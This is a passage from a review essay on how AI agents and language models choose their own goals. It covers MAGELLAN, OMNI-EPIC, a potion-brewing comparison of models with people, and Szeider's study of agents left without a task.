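The larger goals that ChatGPT proposed were all some form of recipe, differing in the ingredients or in whether the meal should be vegetarian or colourful. The researchers attribute this to the narrowness of the kitchen, and expect the environment to become the main bottleneck as agents improve. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) had similarly predicted that the limits of such an agent's world "will mean the limits of its language".

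The kitchen limits what the agent can achieve. If ChatGPT proposed serving dinner to twelve guests, the agent couldn't do it, because there are no guests. But the kitchen doesn't explain why the proposals were all meals. The same commands allow the agent to hide the knife or fill the dishwasher with fruit, and the relabeller described goals like "pack potatoes and apples in the dishwasher". The proposer probably stuck to meals partly because writing about kitchens is usually about cooking, and partly because it built on relabelled goals, whose examples also came from a kitchen.

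### MAGELLAN and the impossible goals

An open vocabulary makes it easy to state impossible goals. Teodorescu and colleagues also warned that a goal space built from language may be far too large for an agent to practise every goal in it. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) tackled both problems in *MAGELLAN*, using Little-Zoo, a text version of Playground with eight actions for moving to objects, grasping them and letting go.

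A goal in Little-Zoo is an instruction together with the objects in the scene, which gives about 20 million combinations. Most are impossible. "Grow lion", for example, fails if the scene has no water, because the chain of steps that ends with feeding a lion begins with growing a plant. The researchers trained agents on samples that kept the proportions of the full space:

| Kind of goal | Share |
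|---|---|
| impossible | 80% |
| grasping something | 16% |
| growing a plant | 3.2% |
| growing a herbivore | 0.7% |
| growing a carnivore | 0.1% |

The agent chooses which of these goals to practise but doesn't invent them. The same is true of the agent in *HERAKLES* (2025), whose goal space is also supplied from outside.

Choosing goals at random would waste four fifths of the agent's time. The IMAGINE paper suggested choosing them by learning progress instead, but learning progress is hard to measure in such a large space. If an agent spread 500,000 episodes evenly over 25,000 goals, it would try each one only 20 times.

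MAGELLAN therefore predicts progress. A small language model reads a goal g, and a further network turns the model's internal representation of it into C(g), the estimated probability that the agent will succeed. Training adjusts both to fit the agent's recent successes and failures. The system also keeps older versions of the estimator, so it can compare two estimates for any goal:

progress(g) = | C_now(g) − C_earlier(g) |

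If the estimate for a goal has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, its progress is 0.3. Goals the agent mastered long ago and impossible goals both score about 0. Because the formula uses the absolute change, a goal the agent is forgetting also gets a high score. The agent favours goals with high scores but picks some at random, and the random share starts at 100% and falls to 20%.

Similar goals have similar representations, so practising one also changes the estimates for others. But before training, the language model's representations showed no clear grouping of Little-Zoo's goals, and the method worked poorly when the researchers kept the model fixed. After training, most of the impossible goals lay apart from the rest.

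MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach 90% success on every kind of possible goal. An agent that tracked each goal separately never mastered the carnivore goals. On goals outside the training set, MAGELLAN's estimates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for separate tracking. An agent that used goal groups defined by experts, including one for all the impossible goals, learned faster than MAGELLAN and had an average error of 0.09.

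In MAGELLAN, the learning-progress filter is also a limit, because an agent may hardly ever try a goal that its language includes and that it could learn. An impossible goal and a possible one that the agent hasn't begun to learn both score 0, so the filter treats them the same. The estimator did place some carnivore goals among the impossible ones, which the researchers think happened because the agent hadn't fully mastered them. The agent practices a goal that scores 0 only when it picks that goal at random. Once random choices make up 20% of episodes, they give carnivore goals as a whole about one episode in 5,000. With the experts' five groups, a random choice picks a group first, so carnivore goals would get about one episode in 25.

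### Writing the goal as code

Designers chose the basic conditions in the hand-built languages of formulas and programs, but a language model that writes code can add a new condition whenever a goal needs one. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) used this ability to generate both the goals and the worlds in which a simulated robot pursues them.

The system starts with a few example tasks and keeps an archive of tasks that robots have learned or failed to learn. A language model reads some similar tasks from the archive and proposes a new one in words. It then writes a Python program that sets up the scene, moves everything according to the simulator's physics, gives rewards and decides when an attempt ends. In one example, the robot has to kick a ball into a moving target. If it has to steer the ball around the target instead, the scene can stay the same and only the reward function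 needs to change.

Faldor and colleagues point out that Python can express any computation, so the method could in principle create any task that a computer can simulate. The version they built is limited to one physics simulator and a robot with six actions: doing nothing, moving forwards or backwards, turning left or right, and jumping. The robot has no action for picking things up. The model could propose tying a knot and write a program to reward it, but the robot couldn't tie one unless the program moved the rope. Failed tasks also go into the archive, where they help the model choose later tasks within the robot's abilities. The robot's limits can therefore affect which goals the model proposes, as well as which ones the robot achieves.

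The program can also fail to match the sentence. The model gets up to five attempts to repair code that doesn't run, but code that runs can still reward the wrong behaviour. This would happen if the task were to finish an obstacle course without touching anything red and the program never checked for red objects. A separate success detector may catch some of these mistakes.

The last restriction is a filter for interesting tasks. A robot could spend forever learning to kick a ball into a goal from slightly different positions, and each version would be new and learnable. Before training starts, a language model therefore compares the proposed task with similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't different in an interesting way. *OMNI* (2023) introduced this filter and reports that it works better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone. The filter relies on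 the assumption that a model trained on human writing has picked up a human sense of what is worth doing.

### Choosing among six potions

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested part of that assumption by comparing 175 people with five language models in a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player chose one of six potions as a goal and guessed its recipe of two or four ingredients. The game then showed whether the guess was right. After some practice, players chose their own goals for 144 turns, then took a surprise test on all the recipes. They earned nothing extra for learning the recipes.

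The researchers measured how widely players spread their choices with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of turns spent on potion i. H is 0 for a player who always chooses the same potion and ln 6, or 1.79, for one who chooses all six equally often. Raising e to the power H gives a number that is easier to read, roughly how many potions the player was in effect choosing among. The averages were:

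| Player | Entropy | Potions in effect | Repeated the last goal | Correct in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 1.67 | 5.3 | 54% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 4.5 | 53% | 99% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 4.1 | 35% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 1.2 | 94% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 93% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 93% | 16% |

GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and kept repeating it, so it was right 87% of the time before the test, compared with 40% for people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive but right only 7% of the time. In all 50 runs, it chose the first potion on the list most often. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to imitate people, spread its choices across the potions but learned little.

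The vocabulary can't explain these differences, because every player had the same six goals. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Qwen's entropy to 0.73 but lowered GPT-5's to 0.04. Telling GPT-5 to act like a human participant made little difference. The conclusions still held when a later model, GPT-5.4, played the game on the same kind of screen as the people.

The models may have treated a correct potion as the only goal of the game. In that case, GPT-5's choices would be sensible, and a prompt to learn all six recipes would probably change them. But the goal of learning every recipe would then come from the prompt, whereas most of the people explored widely without being asked to learn every recipe.

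Gemini's results show that language models don't always choose so narrowly, although the entropy of its choices was still significantly lower than people's. A game with six goals also gives little idea of how a model would choose among the millions of goals it can put into words.

### Agents without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six language models in the prompt that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and at the end of each cycle it wrote a note for the next. The models could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, who answered briefly.

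Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| Pattern | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| carrying out a project | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| running experiments on themselves | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| philosophising about their own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

In one project, o3 studied how ants find routes, designed an algorithm based on their method and wrote a program to test it, but had no way to run the program. In one run, Gemini predicted its own next action incorrectly.

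In 11 of the 18 runs, the agents mostly investigated themselves. The models can write about any subject, but the set-up encouraged this narrow choice. The prompt described the agents as existing in cycles and designed for "continuous exploration", and their tools let them do little except think, write and talk to the operator. In the Gemini run, the operator also explained that the purpose was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate its interests, and the agent then chose emergence as its topic. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* argues that any system prompt constrains an agent's goals, even one as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment".

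Szeider's method also makes the consistency within models less surprising. The temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies at random, was set between 0 and 0.2, so repeated runs should resemble each other, although Grok still produced all three patterns at a temperature of 0. The patterns are also so broad that designing an ant algorithm and building a system for organising notes both count as projects. A finer classification would have shown more variety.

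Both studies suggest that language models often choose from a much narrower range of goals than they can express. People also ignore nearly every goal they could put into words, but Molinaro and colleagues found that most models spread their choices far less than people do, and that separate runs of the same model vary less than people do among themselves. Szeider didn't compare models with people, so we can't tell from his results whether people with the same prompt and tools would have chosen more varied goals.

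### Whether goals inherit the biases of their language

In 2022, Colas and colleagues argued that goals built from other people's descriptions also reflect those people's concepts and interests. In their example, IMAGINE, a partner describes objects, their properties and what the agent does to them, so the agent imagines goals about the same things. They concluded that cultural biases pass to the agent and influence which goals it selects.

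The first part is nearly true by construction. IMAGINE's agent can aim to grasp "furniture" because its partner groups sofas and lamps under that word. If the partner instead had a word for things that belong near a window, the agent could have goals about those.

But the agent doesn't inherit everything from its partner's language. Colas and colleagues write that the imagined goals respect the regularities of that language, in content as well as structure, but the agent also imagines growing furniture, so it learned the words without the idea that only living things grow. IMAGINE also provides no evidence about cultural differences, because all its experiments used a partner with the same categories.

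The claim looks more plausible for language models, which learn what people write about as well as the words they use. ChatGPT's preference for meals in a kitchen and the effect of the 11 example descriptions on LMA3 both fit it. Colas and colleagues also warned that cultural information can help an agent search, for example by indicating that knives are usually in kitchens, but can also make it give up too early on something promising. Their example of the second effect is astronomy, where cultural support for an Earth-centred universe delayed acceptance of a Sun-centred one.

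The studies of free choice suggest that the language of the goals is only part of the explanation. Molinaro and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated their game with invented words in place of potions and ingredients, so associations with particular words can't account for most of the narrowness in that game. Szeider's models also learned from broadly similar human writing, but GPT-5 always chose projects and Opus always chose philosophy. The companies' later training, which teaches a model how to respond to users, may have mattered more than the culture reflected in that writing.

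A direct test could use Playground with three social partners. The first would keep the present categories. The second would divide the same objects differently, for example into indoor and outdoor things, using the same number of words and sentences. The third would rename the original categories, to measure the effect of wording alone. Researchers would then compare the agents' behaviour as well as the sentences they imagine. If only the agent taught the different categories explored differently, that would be good evidence that a partner's concepts affect an agent's behaviour through language.

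Researchers could train copies of the same network, each on writing from a different community, and place the resulting agents in the same environment. People who didn't know where the agents' goals came from could sort them, and the researchers could compare them with goals chosen by members of each community. Prompting a single model in several languages would take less compute but be less convincing, because its goals might reflect the same preferences in every language.

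To test whether experience can correct an inherited bias, as Colas and colleagues hope, researchers could also place an agent whose goals come from a language model in a version of Playground where sofas grow when watered. Unlike IMAGINE's agent, this agent might never try watering a sofa, since people rarely write about watering sofas.
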